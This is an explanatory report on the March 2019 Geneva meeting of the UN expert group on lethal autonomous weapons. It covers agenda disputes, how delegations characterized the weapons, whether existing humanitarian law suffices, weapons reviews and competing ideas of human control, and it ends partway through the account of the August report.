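# The March 2019 Geneva meeting of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

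## How the meeting was set up and why it opened with a dispute

From 25 to 29 March 2019, government delegations met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call killer robots. States had no agreed definition of LAWS, but the term roughly means weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these two steps a weapon's critical functions. The delegations met as a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which was open to every state party to the treaty under which it was set up. Other states, international bodies and civil society also attended. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, North Macedonia's chargé d'affaires in Geneva, chaired the meeting. The Group could make recommendations but could not adopt rules.

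### The Convention and its consensus rule

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and came into force in December 1983. States use it to prohibit or restrict particular weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. As UN Geneva explained when it announced the meeting, the Convention contains only general provisions, and all the prohibitions are in protocols annexed to it. One protocol, for example, bans blinding laser weapons. The drafters chose this structure to keep the treaty flexible. States could therefore deal with LAWS by adding a protocol, without reopening the Convention.

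By 2019 the CCW had 125 member states, known as High Contracting Parties. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference roughly every five years. At the annual meeting, they set the Group's mandate and make the final decision on its recommendations.

All of these bodies decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single state's objection stops a proposal. The High Contracting Parties wrote this rule into the Group's mandate, whose text for 2018 appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The rule covers the Group's work, which in practice includes the timetable, as well as its report. ICT4Peace (2019), a Swiss foundation that follows the negotiations, gave the rule as one reason for the talks' slow progress and contrasted the CCW with the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

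### How the Group came about

CCW states first discussed LAWS at an informal meeting in 2014. Ninety states attended the second informal meeting, in April 2015, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. After a third, the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 made the talks formal and created the Group. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", as quoted in *Convergence* (2019) by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. This fell well short of an instruction to negotiate a treaty, and states that wanted no treaty could cite it.

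The March 2019 meeting was the Group's fourth, after one in 2017 and two in 2018, and the seventh on the subject overall. In 2018 the Group met for ten days under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and ended the year with ten "possible" guiding principles, among them that existing law applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles were called "possible" because delegations had affirmed them only "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so everything in them was still open to argument in March 2019.

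The Group also had less time than the year before. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) recounts that the High Contracting Parties agreed to continue the talks at their annual meeting in November 2018. However, they gave the Group only seven days for 2019, five in March and two in August, down from ten in 2018. Campaigners blamed the cut on Russia alone, while UN Geneva gave no reason in its announcement.

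The Campaign is a coalition that seeks a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In *Time to get serious before it's too late*, its coordinator, Mary Wareham (2019), put its size at 100 non-governmental organisations in 54 countries. On the opening day, Wareham wrote that the Campaign was not leaving the CCW "yet", but that states would have to pursue a ban treaty by another path if they did not agree by November to start negotiating.

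### The chair's agenda

Gjorgjinski consulted delegations informally at the start of the year. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), they asked for a discussion among governments that aimed at an outcome, so he left out the general debate, the round of prepared national statements that usually opens such meetings. This saved a good deal of time, since the opening exchange of views in April 2018 had included nearly fifty speakers.

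He divided the substance into five items:

| Official letter | Subject | When delegations discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a) | Challenges that the new technologies may pose to international humanitarian law | Tuesday morning |
| 5(b) | Characterization: which features mark out the weapons under discussion | Monday afternoon |
| 5(c) | The human element in the use of lethal force, and human-machine interaction | Tuesday afternoon |
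| 5(d) | Potential military applications | Monday morning |
| 5(e) | Options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges | Wednesday |

Some daily reports from that week letter the items differently, with military applications as 5(c) and characterization as 5(d). UN Geneva listed the items in that order before the meeting, so the letters probably changed later. The table follows the chair's summary.

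Four of the five items carried over from 2018. Gjorgjinski proposed the only new one, 5(a), taking the idea from the introductory sentence of the 2018 principles, which refers to "potential challenges" to international humanitarian law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, credits the principles with prompting all five items, but the Group was already working through the other four in April 2018, months before it finished the principles.

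International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties may fight once an armed conflict has begun. Three of its rules apply to attacks. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their fire at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible beforehand to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Autonomy in the critical functions raises a legal question because each rule calls for a judgement about a particular situation.

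Two further pieces of law came up throughout the week. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review, and ICT4Peace pointed out that the assessment stays with that state. The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases no treaty covers. Opponents of LAWS often rely on it, since no treaty mentions such weapons.

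The chair also circulated guiding questions for each item. He wanted to analyse a complicated technology using existing IHL, and most of the questions are quite specific. Under 5(a) he asked whether autonomy in the critical functions makes it harder for commanders and individual combatants to apply the three rules on attacks, and what difficulties states had met in reviewing such weapons. Under 5(b) he asked whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to its separate tasks. For 5(d) he started from weapons already in service, such as air defence systems, loitering weapons, naval mines and "sentry" guns, and asked how much human involvement their use involves today. Such questions call for definite answers, which not every delegation wanted to give.

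### The opening morning

Michael Møller, the head of the UN's Geneva office, opened the week by reading the delegates a message from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Guterres called machines that can select and kill people with no human taking part "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and wrote that international law should ban them. Human Wrongs Watch's *Autonomous Weapons that Kill Must Be Banned* (2019) adds that he urged the experts to push ahead with their work. He was asking for much more than the mandate offered. His message gave campaigners a line to quote, but it was not binding because a Secretary-General has no say in CCW decisions.

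The delegations then had to adopt the agenda, confirm the rules of procedure and settle the organisation of work, which allots time to each item. In April 2018 the Group had done all of this at its first sitting.

This time someone objected. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a session-by-session record that often leaves states unnamed, describes a strong proposal to shorten the time for the human element and to delete the chair's questions, on the ground that they would take time from substantive discussion. Several delegations resisted, arguing that the human element was important and needed the longer slot, and that delegations could be pragmatic and decide for themselves when to address the questions.

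The next proposal was a compromise, a footnote explaining that the questions were only indicative, came from the chair and did not need consensus. One delegation rejected the footnote and suggested moving the questions into a separate "food for thought" paper. Gjorgjinski answered that he had meant them as food for thought from the start, and that the Group would discuss them in dedicated sessions.

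Ray Acheson (2019), who covered the week for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, identified Russia as the country that Digital Watch had not named. In *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, Acheson wrote that Russia delayed the start of discussions for 45 minutes by demanding less time on human control. Other delegations defended the meeting's programme, on which the chair had consulted them in advance. The chair eventually agreed to cut some of the time for the human element, and the meeting began.

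Acheson put the first two days at twelve hours of discussion, or about three hours a session, so the 45-minute dispute took up roughly a quarter of the first session, even though it involved a complaint about wasting time. Acheson saw this as a stalling tactic and compared it with the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus, where states have kept talks deadlocked for twenty years by refusing to adopt a programme of work. Acheson's organisation belongs to the Campaign and wants a ban, so this is a partisan reading. Digital Watch independently recorded both demands, however, so the underlying facts are fairly secure. Only the dispute's length, the naming of Russia and the chair's concession rest on Acheson alone.

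Russia had a reason to care how much time the meeting spent on "human control". It regarded the concept as subjective and open to politicisation by others, while most participants saw it as the most likely basis for an agreement. Less time on the item reduced the chance of agreed language. Delegations still worked through the chair's questions session by session, according to Digital Watch's later reports, and the UN annexed the questions to the Group's final report.

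### The rest of the week and who took part

Once the programme was settled, delegations covered four of the five items by Tuesday evening and discussed the options for action on Wednesday. They spent Thursday and Friday in informal talks on the chair's draft summaries of the earlier sessions. Acheson (2019) reported in *Preventing a march toward dystopia* that delegates reacted to the drafts and corrected them. Gjorgjinski planned further consultations on the texts over the following months. In its closing statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) acknowledged that having a draft text had focused the discussion, but thought it a shame that the documents were "merely summaries".

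About 80 states took part in March. The exact number is unclear because the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) covers the March and August sessions together. It lists 83 High Contracting Parties and six observer states, so at most 89 states attended in March. The list also includes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the European Union, the UN's disarmament research institute, and many campaigners and academics.

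ICT4Peace found African delegations largely absent from the debate. It suggested that this was because African missions are often small and another UN expert group, on preventing an arms race in outer space, was meeting at the same time. The participants' list fits this explanation quite well. Nine of the 89 states on it are African, and five of those registered only one or two people for the whole year, while the United States registered fourteen. Twelve African states had taken part the year before. South Africa had also been able to speak for the entire African Group in the general debate of April 2018, but the 2019 programme had no slot for such a statement.

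The gap had some political significance. ICT4Peace lists seven African states in favour of a ban, and two of them, Ghana and Zimbabwe, attended as observers in 2018 but do not appear among the 2019 participants.

States submitted six working papers for the March meeting. Some counts give seven, but the seventh, the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), carries the date 20 August and belongs to the second session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the six:

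- Russia, on the opportunities and limitations of military uses of LAWS
- Australia, on its national "system of control" over weapons
- Japan, on a possible outcome for the Group in 2019
- Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, jointly, with a "food for thought" paper
- the United States, on implementing IHL when using autonomy in weapons
- Argentina, with a questionnaire on how states review new weapons

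Three of the papers came from Russia, Australia and the United States, which Acheson counted among the five states opposed to every proposed new instrument, even a non-binding one. Of the states listed as calling for a ban, only Argentina wrote one of the papers, and it dealt with weapons reviews, which existing law already requires.

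## Which weapons were at issue and whether existing law covers them

### Weapons already in service

Delegations spent what was left of Monday morning on military applications. Gjorgjinski's questions about weapons already in service covered six types:

- air defence systems
- missiles
- active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle or position
- loitering weapons, which stay in the air over an area until they find a target
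- naval and land mines
- "sentry" weapons, which guard a fixed place

He also asked how states ensure that someone is responsible when such weapons use force. Counting the listed weapons as LAWS could extend new rules to equipment that many armed forces already own, but excluding them would mean the Group was discussing weapons that hardly existed.

In its March working paper, as Digital Watch summarised it, Russia argued that automated systems already in use do not belong in a "special" category that needs restrictions or bans. The working definition that Russia (2018) had given the Group a year earlier covers only unmanned equipment "that is not a munition", which on its face excludes missiles and mines. Russia saw automation as helping lawful conduct because it lets a weapon operate in changing combat conditions with adequate accuracy. It expected LAWS to reduce the use of weapons overall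 and to hit civilians by mistake less often. It suggested using them to destroy military facilities, eliminate terrorist groups, and guard nuclear power stations, dams and bridges.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) lists more benefits. Besides greater precision, the Americans expected automatic logs to help investigators determine what a weapon had done, and software to flag unusual uses much as banks flag suspicious payments. Engineers could make a weapon better at avoiding civilians by updating its software. A weapon that tracked its own fire could help clearance teams by recording where its munitions had failed to explode. The United Kingdom, according to Acheson, argued that autonomous weapons would probably decide more accurately than humans, use less force and strike more precisely in cities.

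These were predictions. The American paper has examples but no casualty figures, and the weapons already in service offer only limited evidence for them. The ICRC observed in its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019), delivered on Wednesday, that existing autonomous weapons are generally used only against objects, for defence, where there are few civilians and a person can switch them off. A good record under those conditions would be weak evidence of how such weapons would perform in a crowded city.

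Austria, Canada and Ireland responded by raising the risk of bias, according to Acheson. Software that recognises targets often learns from example data, and if the data are skewed, the weapon may misjudge some groups of people more often than others. Acheson feared machines that kill people because of their skin colour, sex or disability. According to Digital Watch, the chair added on Tuesday that unreviewed data sets create the most risk.

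The Group also shortened its text on bias. Drafts of the August report warned that biased data "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted version mentions possible bias in data sets but omits those words. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, recounts that Ireland and South Africa asked why the words had been removed, since no one had objected to them, and that the question was brushed aside. In November, Gjorgjinski used the same words in his own summary, which did not need consensus and which the United Nations published as his point of view.

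Some governments counted fast decisions as an advantage of autonomous weapons. At a Campaign side event on Tuesday, the technology worker Liz O'Sullivan argued that such speed would prevent humans from predicting a weapon's decisions or responding to them in real time. In Monday's session, delegations warned of an arms race involving both states and non-state actors.

According to the chair's summary, which covers March and August together, several delegations also argued that a state which risks fewer of its own soldiers may resort to force more readily. Others replied that a force which loses no one feels less pressure to shoot back at once, which reduces the risk of escalation. Both could be true, since the first argument concerns the decision to start using force and the second concerns behaviour once a crisis has begun.

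### Which features should mark out LAWS

On Monday afternoon the Group turned to characterization, where the first disagreement was over the word "autonomous". Some delegations had in mind a fully autonomous system that operates without any human intervention, decision or command. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg took a similar view in their "food for thought" paper. According to Digital Watch, the paper described a weapon that can complete a whole targeting cycle, ending in lethal force, without human intervention, and can redefine its task without a human as it learns from its surroundings. Another delegation objected that autonomy is relative and preferred to speak of weapons with "autonomous features or functions".

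Few weapons, if any, would meet a test of full autonomy, so a rule based on it would require little of states and change little. The ICRC said many states had expressly denied any intention of developing weapons beyond all human control, which it thought would almost certainly be unlawful anyway. A test based on autonomy in individual functions would cover some air defence systems and mines. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, report that states generally agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. States also accepted that autonomy is a spectrum with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

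The ICRC offered a simpler way to sort weapons, by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon that chooses its own target determines the exact time and place of the attack in response to its environment, as some air defence systems already do to a limited extent. The ICRC considered human control essential above all for these weapons. Its test works for crude weapons as well as advanced ones because it does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

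India wanted to treat self-learning, or the ability to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. A weapon with fixed programming can still pick its own targets, but it would fall outside India's test.

Russia and South Korea suggested that the Group discuss the difference between lethal and non-lethal systems, and between weapons meant for people (anti-personnel) and weapons meant for objects such as tanks (anti-materiel). At least eight delegations replied that lethality depends on a weapon's effects, regardless of what its designers intended. They included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and, more surprisingly, the United States, which was closer to Russia on most other questions that week. Acheson added that "lethal" had entered the Group's title years earlier without particular discussion, and dismissed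 both distinctions as a distraction.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects has some relevance, although Ireland thought it had none. The ICRC found that ethical concerns are most acute with weapons that target humans directly, and suggested that public conscience may demand limits or prohibitions on them. But a rule for anti-personnel weapons alone would still leave people exposed, because tanks have crews and buildings have occupants.

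Delegations also disagreed about whether they needed a definition. In The Brussels Times' *Belgium is fighting the introduction of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Didier Reynders, Belgium's foreign and defence minister, calls defining the weapons the first challenge. One delegation in Geneva wanted a clear and universally agreed understanding, and another proposed a working definition. Opponents argued that narrow technical definitions soon go out of date, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define nuclear weapons. The comparison is not very good, because governments broadly knew what a nuclear weapon was when they signed that treaty, while the Group could not settle whether to count weapons already on the chair's list.

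ICRAC (2019), a committee of scientists and other experts who want to limit military robots, was pleased that by Tuesday states had shifted from defining the technology to discussing restrictions on its use. But the argument over definition continued in August, when Russia repeatedly insisted at a late-night session that autonomy is not a key characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons because many existing weapons have it. This frustrated other delegations.

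### Whether existing law is enough

When the Group discussed the question on Tuesday morning, no state disputed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons. Moyes (2019), of the British campaign group Article 36, therefore thought that affirming that IHL applies added nothing. He also objected that IHL applies only in armed conflict, so a principle that mentions only IHL narrows the debate while sounding comprehensive. States disagreed over whether IHL is sufficient.

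The United States presented the fullest case that it is. The American argument begins with whom the law addresses: distinction, proportionality and precautions impose duties on combatants and not on machines. These rules also govern "attacks", and switching on a weapon may be only part of an attack, or no attack at all. It follows that a weapon need not make legal judgements itself, provided that the people using it can comply with the law. The United States applied this to three uses of autonomy:

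- **Striking a target that a person has chosen.** An operator fires a missile at an enemy air defence system, and the missile finds it by comparing the system's emissions with a stored library. The legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" weapon. The added autonomy would make the missile unlawful only if it made the missile inherently indiscriminate. If it makes the missile more accurate, using it might even count as a precaution.
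- **Advising a person who chooses the target.** Whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports it, and how urgent the decision is.
- **Attacking targets that nobody had identified when the weapon was activated.** An active protection system fires at incoming rockets, and anti-tank mines wait in a mountain pass. The commander can comply by intending to hit only military objectives, using a reliable weapon, judging the civilian risk beforehand, and adding precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

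Bonnie Docherty argued the opposite on Tuesday in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019). In her view, fully autonomous weapons would lack the human judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in changing and unforeseen situations. She said the drafters of existing IHL did not have machines in mind when they wrote rules for life-and-death decisions. She wanted a treaty to clarify the law, and pointed out that states have often supplemented the general rules with law on specific weapons, including in the CCW itself.

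Both sides accepted that the law binds people, but they disagreed largely about when a person must make the judgement. The United States held that a commander can make it before activating the weapon. The ICRC held that combatants must keep the ability to assess the context while the weapon is operating. In the case of the minefield in the mountain pass, a commander may judge correctly that only enemy tanks will use the road this week, but a lorry full of refugees may take it a month later. Monitoring and self-deactivation reduce this risk only if someone is watching or has set the right time limit.

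The ICRC's overall position lay between the two. It thought existing rules already limit autonomy but do not settle how much human supervision the law requires, how long and over what area a weapon may operate, or how much unpredictability is tolerable. One delegation went further on Monday, arguing that IHL already prohibits LAWS because such weapons cannot apply its rules. Many other delegations treated human control as a condition of lawful use.

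ICT4Peace noted that the United States and the United Kingdom often replied that there was no empirical evidence of gaps in the law. This argument is weak because armies have barely used these weapons, and most of the evidence would come from using them. The United States and Russia, the main defenders of existing law, have not changed their positions. The United States told the UN in 2024 that IHL already provides the applicable framework, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes a Russian position that is just as firm.

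Docherty also relied on the Martens clause. She argued that the weapons would undermine the principles of humanity because they could not apply compassion or human judgement, and that widespread opposition among experts and the public showed that they conflicted with the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful, but Docherty's argument did not depend on this, since she called the clause a "moral baseline" and also asked for a treaty.

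Docherty also argued that the weapons would create an accountability gap. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Docherty thought it would be legally difficult, and unfair, to hold a commander responsible in this way for a machine's unforeseeable actions. Brazil feared that "the very concept of accountability" would be diluted. Other delegations told the Group that responsibility exists no matter how autonomous the weapon is, and that only the person deploying it can answer for its errors.

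The two sides were partly talking about different things. A state remains responsible for what its forces do, whether or not their weapons are autonomous, but Docherty was concerned with the guilt of individuals. In the American view, the weapon is a tool, so the commander answers for the decision to activate it. This works well when the commander was careless, but less well when a properly tested weapon does something nobody could have expected. The logs the United States proposed would record what happened but could not prove that anyone should have foreseen it.

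### Weapons reviews and the radar example

Delegations that trusted existing law relied heavily on weapons reviews. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it described legal review as a best practice in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) and called review and testing essential in March 2019. On Wednesday a delegation offered a worked example, the AN/TPQ-53 counter-battery radar. Digital Watch did not name the delegation, but it was probably the United States, because the example used Pentagon rules and the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows the United States speaking again on IHL that day.

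The radar tracks incoming mortar rounds, artillery shells and rockets and calculates where they were fired from, so that artillery can fire back. In the American scheme, a person uses the radar's information to choose the target. The delegation said that the radar had gone through a legal review and performance tests. It said the radar acquired targets quite well but had trouble telling types of munition apart and sometimes gave false warnings. It also said that Pentagon rules keep a weapon's mistakes within a tolerable limit.

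The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published the results in its *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015). Soldiers ran the radar for 500 hours in the Arizona desert in June 2015 while others fired 1,542 projectiles. The radar identified every mortar round fired singly. But it classifies a projectile as a mortar round unless it has information to the contrary, so it often mistook single rockets and artillery shells for mortar rounds. It was also poor at detecting mortars that fired in volleys, a common technique.

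The false alarms are more important for the legal argument. The Army allowed at most one false target in 12 hours of operation:

| Radar mode | False targets per 12 hours, no projectiles in the area | False targets per 12 hours, aircraft in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 360-degree | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90-degree, normal | 0.7 | 6 |
| 90-degree, short-range | 6.6 | 5 |

In short-range mode, one radar reported 23 false targets in less than two hours. When a false target appeared as a normal one, the operator could not tell the difference. DOT&E warned that units might waste time and fire at "non-enemy locations".

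The example shows that testing can find and measure specific faults and have consequences. After the radar missed its false-target requirement in a 2014 test, the Army postponed the decision on full production and tested it again, according to DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*. But in one mode the radar's false-target rate was more than six times the "tolerable limit", and the Army was planning to relax the limit to one false target in six hours. By the Americans' own criteria, relying on that mode without other information would be hard to justify unless the decision was very urgent.

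The example is even weaker as evidence about reviews of LAWS, because the radar does not attack anything and people decide whether to fire. Also, the published report assesses military performance, and it treats a false target mainly as something that wastes resources and reduces the crew's trust. A legal reviewer would have to ask who might be living at the "non-enemy location". The delegation said that the legal review had dealt with the distinction between civilians and military objects, but the published test results do not measure how well the radar supports that distinction. The United States may have had no better example to offer. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that month that no weapon had yet gone through the senior-level review the Pentagon requires for LAWS, because the United States was not developing any such weapons.

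Several delegations doubted that reviews could be relied on so heavily. Austria objected that national procedures do nothing to create international standards. Outsiders seldom see the results of reviews, and the European Union and the Netherlands asked for more transparency and sharing of good practice. The ICRC supported this but insisted that reviews cannot replace internationally agreed limits.

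A weapon that goes on learning may behave differently after reviewers have approved it, a problem that openness would not solve. One delegation warned that even without learning, an algorithm may produce different results in different environments, so it needs to be tested in realistic conditions. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, thought that functions based on machine learning are difficult to review at all. Software updates, which the United States listed as a benefit, also change the weapon, and each one may call for a new review.

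Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) invited all states to describe their review procedures, as a step towards a compendium of good practice. Argentina was concerned that countries which import their weapons often lack the technical and scientific knowledge for a robust review. The questions cover which experts take part, whether the decision is binding, whether anyone keeps a record, whether reviewers consider the Martens clause, and whether the state has ever rejected a purchase. Honest answers would make reviews less opaque, but answering was voluntary, and none of the questions mentions autonomy, software or learning.

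## The dispute over human control

On Tuesday afternoon the Group discussed the human element, an agenda item whose time Russia had managed to shorten. Reaching Critical Will listed 26 states as speakers. Acheson reported that most governments still held that people must control a weapon's critical functions, and some also wanted human control over its design and development. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch (2018) had found "virtually all states" in favour of human control, although a few preferred the terms "intervention" or "judgment" and others added an adjective such as "meaningful" or "effective".

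### What the majority wanted

Supporters of human control argued on legal grounds that only people can make the judgements that the rules on attacks require. Germany added that people can be accountable for a weapon only as long as they keep sufficient control over its critical functions, and it called the definition of the human role "the single most relevant deliverable" of the Group. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Austria, Brazil and Mexico complained that the debate neglected ethics, which the three states thought requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. This ethical argument would still apply if better software one day weakened the legal one.

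The supporters did not all mean the same thing by control. PAX, which collected the European statements, quotes Ireland as wanting a human being to be "the sole decision maker in the targeting process". The Netherlands pointed out that in current practice no single operator usually controls the whole process. Different people set the objective, choose the weapon, estimate the collateral damage and limit when and where the weapon operates. In the Dutch view, an autonomous weapon changes how these people exercise control together but does not remove it. Estonia (2019) argued that no separate rule of international law requires human control, and that such control is a practical means of complying with existing rules. Ireland's position would require a person to decide on each attack, while under the Dutch and Estonian positions decisions made beforehand may be enough.

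On Tuesday morning, delegations distinguished control by design, which concerns how a weapon works, from control in use, according to Digital Watch. Switzerland thought that research, programming and testing already build a significant level of control into a weapon. It asked what level of control people must always keep when they use the weapon, however well others have designed it, but the Group never agreed on an answer.

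### The states with other ideas of control

In its working paper, Australia described a "system of control" that "incrementally builds upon itself", as quoted by Digital Watch, with controls at every stage of design, development, training and use. Acheson understood Australia to mean that a weapon is under sufficient control if people have designed, tested and certified it and then deploy it under rules of engagement and targeting directives. Australia therefore saw little use for the term "human control" in the Group. It did not speak on the item on Tuesday afternoon, although it had opened the discussion of two other items.

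This approach has some merit, since people have already decided most of what a missile will do by the time it is in the air. But a weapon can pass every earlier stage and still meet a situation that nobody foresaw. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), the campaign group Article 36 accused Australia and the United Kingdom of absorbing the problem into a system of bureaucratic mechanisms without answering the central questions. It warned that responsibility could be spread so widely that it falls on nobody. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) examined the Australian system as a way to connect broad principles with military practice, and wrote that this connection needs a legal standard as well as a structure.

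The United States preferred the term "human judgment". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States objected that states interpret "control" differently. The terms also differ in substance, since control suggests that a person can steer or stop the weapon, whereas a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch it and then leaving it alone. On Tuesday the United States said that machines perform some functions better than people, and that less human involvement when force is used would sometimes be more effective.

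The American wording is also vague, since "appropriate levels" sets no minimum. ICT4Peace noted that the United States was also sceptical about defining "human supervision". Some delegations had a better objection, recorded in the chair's summary, that problems can arise between people and machines even when people have full control. For example, an operator who trusts the system too much may approve every recommended strike.

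Russia accepted in its working paper that a person should decide whether and how to use LAWS, and assigned that decision to whoever plans the operation and develops the scenarios for the weapon's mission. But it held that the specific forms of human control "should remain at the discretion of States", and Israel took the same position on Tuesday. That would leave other states with no common standard by which to criticise a weapon.

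The United Kingdom's position is harder to classify. In March it used the term "human control" freely, but it argued that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable, and that focusing on the critical functions alone would probably not ensure control. Like Australia, it relied on the cumulative effect of safeguards over a weapon's life. It said commanders might, for example, limit the types of target, the range, the duration, and the number of attacks before a person has to give further input. They would have to review these limits regularly as the situation changed. The United Kingdom also said that no weapon should have a lethal effect that a responsible person cannot explain afterwards, which is a demanding test for software based on machine learning.

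### Supervision, timing and limits

The ICRC (2019) gave the most detailed account of control, naming three elements: human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, predictability and reliability, and operational constraints.

The ICRC derived the need for supervision from an existing rule. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack, if feasible, once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To obey this rule, someone has to monitor the weapon and the target area, and must have a link to the weapon and enough time to intervene. The ICRC concluded that it would probably be unlawful to use a weapon that does not permit cancellation where circumstances are reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack unlawful. But the duty covers only what is feasible, and the ICRC conceded that autonomy may itself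 make precautions unfeasible. It asked states for their views on this problem. Without an answer, a state could arguably avoid the duty by building a weapon it cannot recall.

The ICRC used "predictability" to mean knowledge of how a weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what effects will follow. Reliability is how consistently the weapon works as intended. A weapon that never malfunctions can still be unpredictable if its surroundings vary. The ICRC considered a weapon unlawful if it sets its own goals or continues learning after deployment, because the user's assessment would immediately become invalid. The Netherlands agreed that existing law prohibits weapons that change their goals independently.

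Delegations disagreed about whether people must supervise a weapon in real time. According to the chair's summary, some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow such supervision. Others said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene. Nobody can stop a rifle bullet once it is fired, but it lands within seconds, while a loitering weapon may search for a target for hours. The argument therefore shows that some period without the possibility of intervention is tolerable, but it does not establish how long that period can be.

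The ICRC warned that operators supervising a system may trust it too much, or may not know what it is doing when they have to step in. But iPRAW, the scientists' panel that had questioned weapons reviews, argued that autonomy can improve supervision, because more frequent updates give operators a better understanding of the situation and a chance to intervene sooner.

Some delegations said that human judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. The ICRC agreed, reasoning that the risk of violations grows with the time between activation and strike and with how much the surroundings vary. It did not specify a time limit, and a single limit would make little sense because less may change in an hour on the open sea than in five minutes in a market.

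If limits are tight enough, a commander may be able to judge the whole operation in advance. iPRAW called this "boxed autonomy". Richard Moyes, speaking for Article 36 (2019), said that limits on duration and area let a commander make an informed judgement about the likely outcome. He also wanted commanders to understand a weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target) and know which other objects might match it. The ICRC doubted that limits could replace the power to intervene. It thought most battlefields were so unpredictable that limits alone would be enough only "in the narrowest of circumstances".

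### An illustration: the loitering weapon

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A commander sends a loitering weapon over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for one hour. It may attack only mobile air defence radars, which it recognises by their emissions. If it finds none, it destroys itself. The commander believes such radars are in the area but does not know where. No delegation discussed this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from the delegations' general positions.

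| Position | Would it accept the weapon? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably | Test results, expected civilian harm, and feasible precautions such as monitoring |
| Australia | Probably | Whether the weapon and its crew have passed every stage of the system of control |
| United Kingdom | Probably | Whether commanders also cap the number of attacks and keep the settings up to date |
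| Russia and Israel | Each state would decide | That state's own rules |
| ICRC | Rarely, unless someone can cancel the attack | Who is watching the area, and how likely it is to change |
| Ireland | No, unless a person approves the strike | Who takes the final decision to attack |

Suppose a bus full of civilians breaks down beside one of the radars after forty minutes. The radar is still a military target, and the weapon would identify it correctly. But the expected civilian harm has risen, and a sensor tuned to radar emissions cannot detect that. Restricting the weapon to one type of target therefore helps with distinction but does little for proportionality. The limits on time and area make such an event less likely. Supervision lets an operator respond to it if they can see the bus and enemy jamming does not cut the link.

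In an empty desert, even the ICRC might accept the weapon without a link. In a town it would almost certainly want someone to be able to cancel the attack. The United States might also reject the weapon there, if the expected civilian harm was excessive or the commander had neglected feasible precautions. Ireland's answer would be the same in both places. Everyone would need to know whether any civilian radar in the area gives off similar signals.

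### How the term left the August report

Delegates discussed the chair's summary of this item informally on Friday, 29 March, and Gjorgjinski circulated further drafts in May, June and August. The version he issued on 19 August, the evening before the Group met again, still proposed that states spend part of the next two years reaching common understandings of human control. Russia had refused to take part in the informal consultations. Acheson recounts in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (2019) that Russia arrived on Tuesday with a long list of changes and tried to remove every reference to human control, ethics and morality, even though earlier sessions had agreed on language about them.

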